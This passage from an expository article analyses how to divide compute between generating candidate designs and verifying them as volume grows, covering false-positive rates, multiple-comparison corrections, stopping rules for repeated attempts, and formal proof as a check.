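The system generates S solutions and checks each one V times, for S × V checks in all. The researchers tried many combinations of S and V with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, and fitted curves to the most successful combinations at each budget C. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, so they concluded that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks on each.

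This sounds like advice to let review lag behind generation, but it means the opposite for the total amount of review. Total checks grow as C^(0.57 + 0.39), or C^0.96, which is almost in proportion to the whole budget. Raising the number of solutions tenfold multiplies the checks on each by 10^(0.39/0.57), or about 4.8, and the total number of checks by about 48. The table starts from one check per solution and takes a check to be twice as long as a solution, as in the experiments with the fine-tuned checker:

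| Solutions | Checks on each | Total checks | Share of computation spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 67% |
| 10× | 4.8× | 48× | 91% |
| 100× | 23× | 2,300× | 98% |

Under these exponents, giving checking a constant share of resources is roughly right only once checking already takes nearly all of them. An operator who keeps one check per candidate as volume grows would increase review in step with generation but still do far less checking than the fitted optimum.

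The bottom row extrapolates the curves well beyond the data. The researchers sampled at most 128 solutions per problem and 128 checks per solution, on 128 high-school competition problems. They report that solutions also outpaced checks per solution with other models, but nobody has shown that the same exponents apply to code changes or neural network layers. The researchers also aimed to pick one answer per problem. A company that merges every accepted change instead needs a low error rate across all of them, which may call for a different division between generating and checking.

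In the same experiments, when computation was limited, the model did better by skipping checks, generating more solutions and submitting the most common answer. The fine-tuned checker needed eight times as much computation to match this majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had no special training as a checker, needed four times as much to match the vote and 64 times as much to beat its best result by 1.7%. Checking helped more on difficult problems. On AIME, a harder competition, it nearly doubled the success rate of voting but used 256 times the computation.

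Designers can rarely use majority voting. Two solutions to a mathematics problem agree if they reach the same number, but two useful neural network layers may be completely different, and the most common design in a batch may simply be the most obvious one. Designers therefore need some form of checking, and the quality of the checker matters a great deal. A fine-tuned checker reached the same success rate as an untrained one with as little as a sixteenth of the computation.

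### Choosing the split from a pilot

Iyengar thinks no fixed rule works and that an operator should measure first. His planner, SPLIT, chooses which models to sample from, how many candidates to draw and how much to check them. It needs a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 candidates for each practice task, that records whether each candidate was correct and what the verifier decided.

SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how difficult the tasks are, how much that difficulty varies, and whether different models fail on the same tasks. It also estimates how often the verifier accepts good and bad candidates, and how often repeated checks of one candidate agree. It then lists the plans that fit the budget. If the budget is 64 units per task, and each candidate and each judgement by an AI model uses one unit, the operator could draw 32 candidates and judge each once, 16 and judge each three times, or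 six and judge each nine times. SPLIT predicts each plan's chance of submitting a correct answer, using an extended version of the success formula for a single choice, and selects the plan with the highest predicted chance.

Iyengar tested the planner on tasks that were new to it. He measured *regret*, which is how many percentage points a method's success rate falls below that of the best plan on the list, chosen with hindsight. The comparison below concerns how many AI judgements to use for each candidate. The results are averaged over a range of budgets, on competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

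| Regret in percentage points | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| One judgement per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judgements per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On the mathematics problems, extra judgements barely helped, and a single one was close to the best choice. On the science questions, moving from one judgement to nine raised success by 4.8 points when the system drew 64 candidates. An operator would have had to measure to know which case applied, because the value of repeated AI judgements depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap. Even on the science questions, where extra judgements helped most, using nine did worst at a given computing budget because it left too little computation for generating candidates.

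The gap was widest when SPLIT also chose which model to use, on another set of mathematics problems with a simulated verifier. Its regret was 0.54 points, against 11.95 for the adapted Singhi rule. That figure is not evidence against the original exponents, because Iyengar's version always uses the strongest model. Small budgets did not cover even one sample from that model, so the rule submitted nothing, while SPLIT drew three samples from a model that used less of the budget per sample and solved 36% of the problems. On programming-contest problems, the adapted rule did very slightly better than SPLIT, with a regret of 0.78 points against 0.82.

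Software repair resembles automated design more closely. Iyengar used a coding agent's recorded attempts at 492 real software issues, along with another model's estimate of the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were good and there were no others to replace them. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for always using 0.5. This advantage depended on modelling how the verifier's accuracy varied between issues. A simpler version of SPLIT, which assumed that the verifier was equally accurate on every issue, had a regret of 2.36, hardly better than the fixed rule.

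SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the plans. If it predicts success rates of 50% and 45% for two plans whose true rates are 40% and 35%, both forecasts are ten points too high, but it still selects the better plan. In the mathematics test with the simulated verifier, the largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, about twenty times the regret.

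The main obstacle to using the method for design is the amount of testing the pilot requires. In the mathematics test, the pilot used 64 problems with 32 answers each, or about 2,000 answers, which could be labelled from an answer key. For a neural network layer or a molecule, each label requires an experiment. ASI-Arch gave only about 150 of its designs a second test, so a pilot of 2,000 would have required more than ten times as much testing. The pilot must also come from the generator that the operator will use. When Iyengar forecast the performance of software agents from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method badly underestimated the newer agents. A team that replaces its model every few months has to run a new pilot each time.

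### Why no single split works everywhere

Avestimehr and colleagues explain why theory alone cannot determine how to divide a budget between generating candidates and checking them. Suppose a system generates N candidates, ranks them and checks only the top m. The best choice of N and m depends on how quickly the share of good candidates falls from the top of the ranking to the bottom. That rate differs between generators and between fields, so there is no general formula for dividing the budget without that information.

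For example, suppose that generating a candidate uses 1 unit of the budget and checking it uses 9, that 1% of candidates are good, and that the check makes no mistakes. A budget of 1,000 units covers generating and checking 100 candidates, which yields one good design on average. The same budget covers generating 550 candidates and checking the 50 ranked highest. On average, this yields half a good design if the ranking is no better than chance, and 5.5 if it puts every good design in the top 50. The second plan is better whenever the ranking more than doubles the share of good designs among those checked. An operator can justify letting generation outgrow review only with evidence that the ranking does this.

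If a system checks every candidate, it can process B/(g + t) candidates, where B is the budget, g is the cost of generating a candidate and t is the average cost of checking one. The number of new good designs is proportional to that figure, as long as duplicates are rare. When checking costs far more than generating, g hardly matters. With a budget of 10,000 units, a generation cost of 1 and a checking cost of 99, the system processes 100 candidates. Free generation would raise that to 101, while halving the cost of a check would raise it to 198. Protein design and most architecture search are in this position, so a hundredfold fall in the cost of generating candidates barely increases the number of good designs.

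Better checks may also cost more. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a verifier whose false-positive rate falls as the operator spends more computation, w, on each candidate, in proportion to w^(−a), where a larger a means that extra effort helps more. They then minimise the cost per good design, counting each false acceptance as cancelling one good design. When checking is much cheaper than generating, the best effort per candidate is proportional to

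(U/M)^(1/(a + 1))

where U is the share of candidates that are bad and M is the share that are good and new. If a = 1 and new good designs become a hundred times rarer, each candidate should get about ten times as much checking. For most designs, though, checking is the expensive step. The same calculation with generation treated as free makes the best effort proportional to (U/M)^(1/a), so with a = 1 each candidate should get about a hundred times as much checking.

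The researchers call their model stylised, and nobody has measured *a* for a real design verifier. But the model does show a weakness in growing review only in proportion to volume. A search that generates a hundred times as many designs will often have used up the easy ideas. If it has, the operator has to check each candidate more thoroughly as well as check more of them, so the total amount of review grows faster than the number of designs.

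## The case for a stricter standard as volume rises

An operator can also respond to higher volume by tightening the acceptance threshold or adding a check that every design has to pass. Either change lowers the false-positive rate, f. How far f has to fall depends on whether the operator wants to limit the number of bad designs in use or their share of all designs in use.

### Limiting the number or the share

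To keep the number of accepted bad designs, N(1 − p)f, constant as N grows, an operator has to cut f in proportion to 1/N. The verifier in the first worked example, with f at 1%, accepts about ten bad designs out of 1,000 candidates. To accept only ten out of a million, it would need an f of 0.001%.

An operator who can tolerate a fixed share of bad designs can keep the standard unchanged as volume rises, provided the base rate and the verifier's error rates stay constant. In the same example, an f of 0.1% keeps the bad share at about 10%, but at a million candidates that is 990 bad designs.

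A company that merges every accepted code change has reason to limit the number of bad changes it accepts. A drug laboratory that retests every compound its screen accepts can instead limit the share of those compounds that are false positives. Statisticians have a standard procedure for each goal, developed for scientists who test many hypotheses at once.

### Splitting the permitted error

A scientist who compares a treatment with a placebo usually reports a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. (It is unrelated to the base rate, p.) If only p-values below 5% are accepted, a single test of a useless treatment has at most a 5% chance of producing a false claim. In a hundred such tests, about five will pass by luck. In automated design, a candidate takes the place of the treatment, and f is the probability that a candidate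 no better than the existing design passes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. *Multiple Comparisons Among Means* (Dunn, 1961) sets out the method for scientists who choose their m comparisons in advance. If they want at most a 5% chance of making any false claim, they limit the chance of a false claim in each comparison to 5%/m. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. That is true however the errors are related, so the correction remains valid for similar designs that share a flaw, as long as the error rate for each test is right.

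Dunn's tables give the standard as the number of standard errors by which a result must differ from zero. When a team has enough data to know the noise precisely, the requirement rises slowly:

| Comparisons | Standard errors required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 3.48 |
| 250 | 3.72 |

The same formula gives 4.06 for a thousand comparisons and 5.45 for a million. Averaging more measurements reduces noise, so a team can meet the stricter standard by testing each candidate more. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, it needs only about 1.6 times as many measurements per candidate to detect the same real improvement nine times in ten.

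A stricter standard is much harder to meet when each test is small. If a team estimates the noise from only about six measurements, the requirement rises from 3.17 standard errors for two comparisons to 9.68 for 250. Extra measurements help only against random noise, so they don't correct a test that consistently overrates some kind of bad design.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that scientists often care less about avoiding every error than about keeping errors to a small share of their findings. They defined the *false discovery rate* as the expected share of accepted findings that are false, counting that share as zero when nothing is accepted. One of their examples was screening chemicals for drug development, where too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing.

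Their procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with qi/m, where q is the tolerated share. It finds the last position at which the p-value is within its limit, and accepts that finding and all those above it. They applied it to a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, in which doctors had made 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. The first five, with q at 5%, were:

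| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |

The Bonferroni correction accepts three findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also accepts a fourth, the reduction in deaths. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, which had 32 real effects, the Bonferroni correction found 42% of them and their procedure found 65%.

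Benjamini and Hochberg also proved that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the loosest threshold α at which αm, an upper estimate of the number of false findings, is no more than a fraction q of the findings accepted. If a team tests more candidates of the same quality, αm and the number of findings accepted grow in proportion, so the threshold stays the same.

The threshold responds to the base rate. Suppose the team tolerates a 10% share of bad designs among those it accepts, and its test detects nine in ten good ones. If 1% of candidates are good, the procedure sets a threshold of about 0.1%. If only 0.1% are good, it accepts fewer designs and tightens the threshold to about 0.01%, without needing the base rate as an input. When no candidate is good, every acceptance is false, and the procedure limits the chance of accepting anything to q, which is 10% in this example.

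The original proof requires the results for bad candidates to be independent of one another, which is doubtful when a search builds new designs from old ones. The procedure also needs a valid p-value for each candidate, and an AI judge that only answers yes or no doesn't supply one.

### Corrections in automated research

A search that generates designs continuously can't collect all the p-values before accepting any designs, so it needs an *online* procedure, which decides on each candidate as it arrives. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a research system around one such procedure, LORD. LORD starts with a small allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it whenever it accepts a finding.

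Under LORD, with a 5% target and a tenth of that as the starting budget, the first candidate needs a p-value below 0.00027. If it passes, the limit for the second rises to about 0.0025. If the first 999 candidates all fail, the limit for the thousandth is about two in ten million. The standard therefore tightens automatically as failures accumulate and relaxes after a success.

In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed 5% threshold produced a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD kept the rate near 1%, well below the 5% target, so a looser standard might have found more real effects and still met the target. Sargsyan also warns that no correction can fix a biased p-value. If generated code has had access to the data later used to test it, its results look better than they are. One component of the system therefore runs generated code in an environment that does not contain the test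 data.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Google DeepMind researchers Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as a tendency to draw cats of a certain colour. The agents reported whatever patterns they judged to be real. The researchers then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

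They then used half of each method's query budget to test the proposed patterns with new data, applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that remains valid when the results depend on one another. This brought the false discovery rate down to roughly the 10% target, but it also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because less of the budget was left for exploring.

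Some of that loss came from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. The procedure scores the evidence for each pattern with an *e-value*, which averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. If a team plans for 100 hypotheses and tolerates a 10% share of errors, a single discovery needs an e-value of 1,000, while ten discoveries need 100 each. A team that planned for 100 hypotheses but tested 50 required e-values twice as large as necessary.

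The researchers' own method, DISCO, bases the standard on the number of hypotheses actually tested, and it made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. But in its standard form, the agent must choose what to test next knowing only which broad band the evidence for each pattern falls into. Without that restriction, the number of tests could depend on lucky results, and the guarantee would fail.

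### When new good designs become rare

The base rate may fall during a long search, because the designs the generator proposes most often turn up early. Later candidates increasingly repeat those designs, and the good designs not yet found are ones it rarely proposes.

Avestimehr and colleagues work out how strict the verifier then has to be. Let M be the chance that a candidate is both good and new, and U the chance that it is bad. The rest are repeats of good designs already found. While repeats within a batch are rare, N candidates add about NτM new good designs and NfU bad ones. The share of additions that are bad is therefore

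fU / (τM + fU)

To keep this share at or below q, the operator needs

f ≤ τMq / (U(1 − q))

Volume cancels out, but M remains. Suppose that half of all candidates are bad, that the verifier accepts nine in ten good ones, and that the operator tolerates a 10% share of bad additions:

| Chance that a candidate is good and new (M) | Highest permitted f | Bad share if f stays at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 10% |
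| 0.1% | 0.02% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 92% |

Volume matters if new designs become rarer because the search is larger. Avestimehr and colleagues analyse a search in which a few good designs come up often and many others come up very rarely. The chance of generating the jth most common design is proportional to 1/j^a, with a above 1, so finding D different designs takes a number of candidates proportional to D^a. If a = 2, a hundred times as many candidates yield only ten times as many designs, and the chance that the next candidate is new falls about tenfold. In that case, the operator has to cut f in proportion to 1/√N to keep the bad share constant. Keeping the number of bad designs constant would require a much larger cut, in proportion to 1/N. The exponent a is an assumption, and it could differ greatly between proteins and code.

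### When the generator learns from accepted errors

False acceptances do more damage when the operator retrains the generator on what the verifier accepted. In Avestimehr and colleagues' simple model of retraining, each round multiplies the odds of generating an accepted design, relative to one the search has not found, by a constant factor. If the factor is 2, those odds are 1,024 times higher after ten rounds.

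Retraining the generator on accepted designs reinforces bad designs as well as good ones. Once the verifier accepts a bad design by mistake, the generator proposes it more often, perhaps along with others like it. The verifier may well repeat the mistake, and the next round of retraining then reinforces these designs further. Meanwhile, good designs that the search missed early become less likely to appear. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the search may never find some of them, however long it runs.

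They also analyse a remedy they call anchoring, in which the operator pulls the generator back towards a fixed starting point at each round, for example by mixing in the original training data. If one round without anchoring would double a design's relative odds, anchoring can limit the total increase to fourfold, however many rounds follow. This requires a pull towards the starting point half as strong as the pull keeping the generator close to its current version. Anchoring doesn't remove bad designs that have already been accepted.

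The model describes only how probabilities shift between designs, not how a neural network learns. Still, it gives operators a reason to be strict from the start, when good designs are common and a loose standard seems safe, because a bad design that gets through in the first round can become more common in every later round.

### The price of extra checks

One way to lower f is to require each design to pass several checks. If the checks make independent errors and each passes 10% of bad designs, two together pass 1%, and k together pass a fraction 0.1ᵏ. If the number of candidates grows from a thousand to a million, f must fall a thousandfold to keep the number of bad designs that pass constant, which requires only three more checks.

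The extra checks add little work if the operator rejects a candidate at its first failure. Every bad candidate gets one check, a tenth get a second, a hundredth get a third, and so on. The average is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or about 1.1 checks per bad candidate, however long the sequence. If 1% of a million candidates are good, going from three checks to six raises the total number of checks by about 2%.

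The larger price is the loss of good designs. If each check passes 95% of them, three more checks keep 0.95³, or 86%, of those that passed before. For the same million candidates:

| Checks required | Bad designs accepted | Good designs accepted | Bad designs removed by the last check | Good designs lost to the last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 990 | 8,574 | | |
| 4 | 99 | 8,145 | 891 | 429 |
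| 5 | 10 | 7,738 | 89 | 407 |
| 6 | 1 | 7,351 | 9 | 387 |

The fourth check removes two bad designs for every good one it discards. The sixth discards 387 good designs to remove nine bad ones, so it is worth having only if the harm from a bad design is more than about 40 times the benefit of a good one.

A stricter standard also doesn't stop review from growing. Every candidate still has to go through the first check, so a thousandfold rise in volume means about a thousand times as many checks in total. About 7,750 designs, nearly all of them good, would reach the sixth check. If a person does that check, the operator has moved the shortage of reviewers to the end of the process.

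Repeated checking has worked at a very large scale on at least one task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. MAKER prompts a model for each move separately and samples answers until one has k more votes than any other.

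If each answer is right with probability r, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of choosing the wrong move is

1 / (1 + (r/(1 − r))ᵏ)

When each answer has a 99% chance of being right, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote cuts the error rate per move about 99-fold. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of at least one error in a million moves is about 64%. With a lead of four, it is about 1%, and the average move needs only about four answers. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

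The formula assumes independent answers. To make that more plausible, Meyerson and colleagues had MAKER discard any answer whose form suggested confusion, such as one in the wrong format, because they expected such answers to contain related mistakes. The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting, since each step has one right answer and the model gives it most of the time. A review panel could vote on designs in the same way, but if most reviewers find a bad design convincing, adding votes will make the panel more likely to accept it.

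### Certifying a very low error rate

An operator who needs a false-positive rate below one in a million also has to test whether the verifier achieves it. By the rule of three, the verifier must reject all of about three million designs known to be bad. If it accepts one, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Even a verifier whose true rate is half the permitted limit would fail the three-million-design test 78% of the time by accepting at least one bad design.

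A limit on the share of bad designs is much easier to certify. In the example where half of all candidates are bad, certifying the permitted rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500 known bad designs. As new good designs become rarer, the number needed rises to 15,000 and then to 150,000.

A software team can produce bad examples in bulk by inserting defects into working code, but those defects may be easier to catch than the ones a generator makes. The team could instead measure each check separately. Testing a check on a thousand known bad designs is enough to place a 10% error rate between about 8% and 12%. If six checks each had a 12% error rate and their errors were independent, all six would miss about three in a million bad designs. But measuring each check alone can't show whether their errors are independent.

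By the rule of three, MAKER's run of about a million correct moves shows only that its error rate per move is below roughly three in a million, which isn't enough to establish a rate of one in a million. The researchers could check every move because the puzzle has a known solution. A team designing neural network layers might be able to identify only 150 bad designs, about as many as ASI-Arch retested. If the team's verifier rejected all 150, the team could claim only that the false-positive rate was below 2%.

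## The case for limiting generation or changing the kind of check

A larger search can leave an operator worse off than a smaller one if a wrongly accepted design does more harm than having no design. For example, a faulty program in use can do far more harm than a task left undone. The formula for choosing one design does not account for this, because it counts a wrong answer and no answer as the same failure. On this view, an operator should limit the number of attempts and go past the limit only with a better kind of check.

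### When another attempt does more harm than good

The argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The paper uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming tasks, each with a few automatic tests. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to each task, so it can catch wrong programs that pass the original ones.

The researchers had each model write 200 programs per task. They simulated a user who tries up to K programs and submits the first that passes the ordinary tests. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. Computation did not reduce the score. They averaged the scores over 1,000 simulations, each with the programs in a different order.

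When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. This is because most tasks were either easy or very hard. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went almost entirely to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. For example, one program that passed was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed the fault because they used only whole numbers.

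The best limit on attempts varied a good deal between models. As attempts increased, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with Llama-3.1-70B but slowly with the Code Llama models, so the best limit for Code Llama was much higher when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they did not measure how much harm a wrong program does in real use. Weak tests on a subset of the tasks accounted for most of the gap they found between weak and strong models, so better tests for those tasks might achieve more than a limit on every task.

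Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by the number of attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted a solution. Human experts and AI judges then assessed a sample of the accepted solutions:

| Attempts needed | Judged wrong by human experts | Judged wrong by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 7% |
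| 3–4 | 35% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 13% |

A team that relied on the AI judge to measure its error rate would have set its limit much too high. Rao and colleagues also trained models on the accepted solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 16 solutions per problem instead of two tripled the number of training examples, but the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell slightly, from 21.7 to 20.7. Wrong solutions may not be the only cause, as the researchers also blame solutions so unusual for the model that learning them requires large changes to it.

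Iyengar measured the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests, for 17 models on HumanEval. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time and has 31% of its wrong programs pass. An operator who switches to a stronger generator still has to measure the false-positive rate again before setting a limit.

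### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a team has 1,000 design tasks, such as software defects to fix. On half of them, each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a good design. On the other half, the generator never produces a good design, and the team can't tell which tasks are which. The verifier accepts every good design and 1% of bad ones. For each task, the team uses the first design that the verifier accepts. Using a good design adds 1 point to the team's score, and using a bad one subtracts 4. Attempts are independent and don't affect the score themselves.

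Each rejection is evidence that the task is unsolvable. On a solvable task, the chance that an attempt is bad and the verifier rejects it is 0.8 × 0.99, or 0.792. On an unsolvable task, the chance of a rejection is 0.99. So each rejection multiplies the odds that the task is solvable by 0.792/0.99, or 0.8. The odds start at 1 and fall to 0.8ⁿ after n rejections.

If s is the current probability that the task is solvable, the next attempt is worth, on average,

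0.2s − 4(0.008s + 0.01(1 − s)) = 0.168s − 0.04(1 − s)

This is positive when the odds, s/(1 − s), are above 0.04/0.168, or about 0.24. After six rejections the odds are 0.26, so a seventh attempt is worthwhile. After seven they are 0.21, and further rejections would only lower them, so the team should stop.

| Attempts allowed per task | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
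| 1 | 100 | 9 | 64 |
| 7 | 387 | 49 | 189 |
| 20 | 476 | 110 | 36 |
| 50 | 481 | 217 | −386 |
| 200 | 481 | 452 | −1,328 |

The last column uses unrounded counts. Raising the limit from 7 attempts to 200 adds 94 good designs and about 400 bad ones. The verifier's false-positive rate stays at 1%, but nearly all the solvable tasks are finished by the twentieth attempt, so that attempt adds about one good design and four bad ones across the remaining tasks.

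The limit depends on how much harm a bad design does. The team should stop after 14 rejections if that harm only equals the benefit of a good design, and after three if it is eight times the benefit.

### Which tasks to give up on

A team with a limited budget also has to decide which task to attempt next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. One keeps working on a task until the verifier accepts a design, so a single hard task can use up the whole budget. The other, Reset-and-Discard, tries every task once, removes the solved ones, and repeats with the rest. On real software issues, the persistent policy needed 17 to 36 times as many attempts as Reset-and-Discard to solve the same number.

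Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per task per round gives the most correct acceptances of any policy that makes independent attempts. This holds even for a quite poor verifier, as long as its false-positive rate and its rate of rejecting good designs add up to less than 100%. But their analysis doesn't penalize false acceptances, so it supports working in rounds but doesn't show when to stop. In the example above, the team would go through its unsolved tasks seven times.

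Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, asks how to divide attempts when some tasks are harder than others. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the team fixes the number of attempts in advance, attempt k + 1 adds p(1 − p)ᵏ to the chance of solving it. For the fifth attempt, this is about 8 percentage points when p is 20%, 1 point when p is 1%, and almost nothing when p is 90%. The best plan therefore gives most attempts to moderately difficult tasks and few or none to nearly hopeless ones. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed used rules that gave the hardest tasks the most attempts. On tasks that a model mostly failed, the best of these rules achieved at most 13% of the possible gain over dividing attempts equally, even when it used the true success rates.

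Giving up on hopeless tasks requires knowing which tasks are hopeless. Bae tested this with the small model Pythia-1.4B on mathematics problems, allowing an average of 16 attempts per problem. Using records of a related model's success on the same problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Without such records, no policy did noticeably better than working in rounds. Asking strong AI models to judge each problem's difficulty from its text added at most 1.7 percentage points. A team that runs the same tests on each new version of its software may have useful records, but a team looking for a new kind of neural network layer probably won't.

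False acceptances can eliminate this gain. With a false-positive rate of 5% and 16 attempts, a task the system can't solve has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of ending with an accepted bad design. The team then considers the task solved and stops working on it. For Pythia-1.4B, the gain from the records fell from 11 points with a perfect verifier to 7 at a false-positive rate of 2%, and to less than 1 at 5%.

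Bae derives the rate at which the gain disappears. If the verifier accepts every good design, the expected number of attempts before it accepts anything on a task is

1 / (p + (1 − p)f)

The gain reaches zero when this number, averaged over all tasks, falls to the number of attempts the budget allows per task. For Pythia-1.4B with 16 attempts, this happens at a false-positive rate of about 5.5%. Half of the possible gain is lost at a rate of about 1.6%.

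These calculations assume independent attempts. Bae warns that when attempts at a task are correlated, each failure is weaker evidence that the task is hopeless. Seven rejected variations on one idea don't show that a different idea would fail. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) covers the harder case of a generator that changes its proposals in response to the verifier's decisions. In that case, even a verifier that is reliable on separate candidates can accumulate false acceptances. Its stopping rule uses e-values, the measure of evidence that DISCO also uses, to limit the false discovery rate no matter how the results within a run depend on one another.

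### What a cap would discard

The obvious objection to a cap is that it discards good designs. In the worked example, stopping at seven attempts misses 94 of the 481 good designs that a longer search would find. The loss can be much greater where the best designs are rare. The cannabinoid-receptor team found its strongest molecules in a library of billions, and would probably have missed some of them if the library's size had been capped.

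Emadi (2026) points out in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that extra resources can't reduce the best result a team could achieve if the team is free to ignore them. When performance falls as a search grows, the problem is the way of searching, and using the same resources differently might still help. The case for a cap is strongest where the operator would put the extra accepted designs into use without a better check, which isn't what happens in drug docking.

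An operator can also reduce the loss by tying the cap to the measured false-positive rate. In the worked example, with everything else unchanged, the best limits are:

| False-positive rate | Attempts allowed | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 240 | 49 | 45 |
| 1% | 7 | 387 | 49 | 189 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 489 | 11 | 446 |
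| 0.01% | 28 | 499 | 2 | 492 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, even the first attempt does more harm than good. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit from 7 attempts to 18, which gives the team 102 more good designs and 38 fewer bad ones. Changing the limit while keeping the 1% verifier would not come close to that improvement.

The measurement has to be accurate, though. If a team measures a rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%, it will stop after seven attempts instead of three. It will then accept 379 good designs and 96 bad ones, and the harm from the bad ones will slightly outweigh the value of the good ones. A team that is unsure of the rate should therefore set its cap using the upper end of the plausible range.

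A simpler cap limits total output to what reviewers can handle. At the software company where each reviewer's load doubled, keeping the load constant would have meant accepting only about half of the changes for review. Some of the excluded changes would have been good, though fewer good changes would be lost if developers had to choose which ones to submit and could recognise their weakest work.

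### Replacing tests with proofs

Formal proof can bring the false-positive rate close to zero for some designs. A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, whereas a test suite tries only a few. Someone first writes the required property in an unambiguous formal language, such as Lean. The generator then produces a design together with a proof that it has the property, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.

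Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as free of false positives. In that case, further attempts can't get bad designs accepted, and the only reason to limit them is the computation they require. The checker may still reject a good design because the generator couldn't find a valid proof, but the generator can try again.

Mathematics has the most experience with this approach. Avestimehr and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, an AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by generating formal proofs and checking them in Lean. Bae used a public collection with 10,000 machine-written attempts at each problem in MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems written in a formal language. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the small model Llama-3-8B proved 40% of the problems. The checker can find the valid proofs, so nobody has to read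 thousands of attempts.

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce a list in which no item is larger than the next. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement but is useless. The statement must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, it doesn't cover the program's speed or memory use. A proof checker is also a program and may have faults. Developers of proof systems often reduce this risk by having a small core program check every step, because a small program is easier for people to examine.

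Designs suit formal proof to the extent that people can state mathematically what makes them good:

| Design | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Correct output for every input | Speed on real machines |
| Change meant only to make code faster | Same results as the old code | Whether the new code is faster in practice |
| New feature in an app | That it never deletes a user's files | Whether users want the feature |
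| Neural network layer | Computation that grows in proportion to text length | Whether the layer helps a large model |
| Protein | Almost nothing about how it behaves in a cell | Whether it binds to its target |

Proof also changes what people have to review. If a generator produces 10,000 versions of one sorting program, reviewers need to check only one statement of what sorting means, however many versions there are. If the 10,000 outputs are unrelated code changes, each needs its own statement, so review again grows with volume. A statement may be much shorter than the code it describes, but reviewers have to notice what it leaves out, which can be harder than finding a mistake in what it includes.

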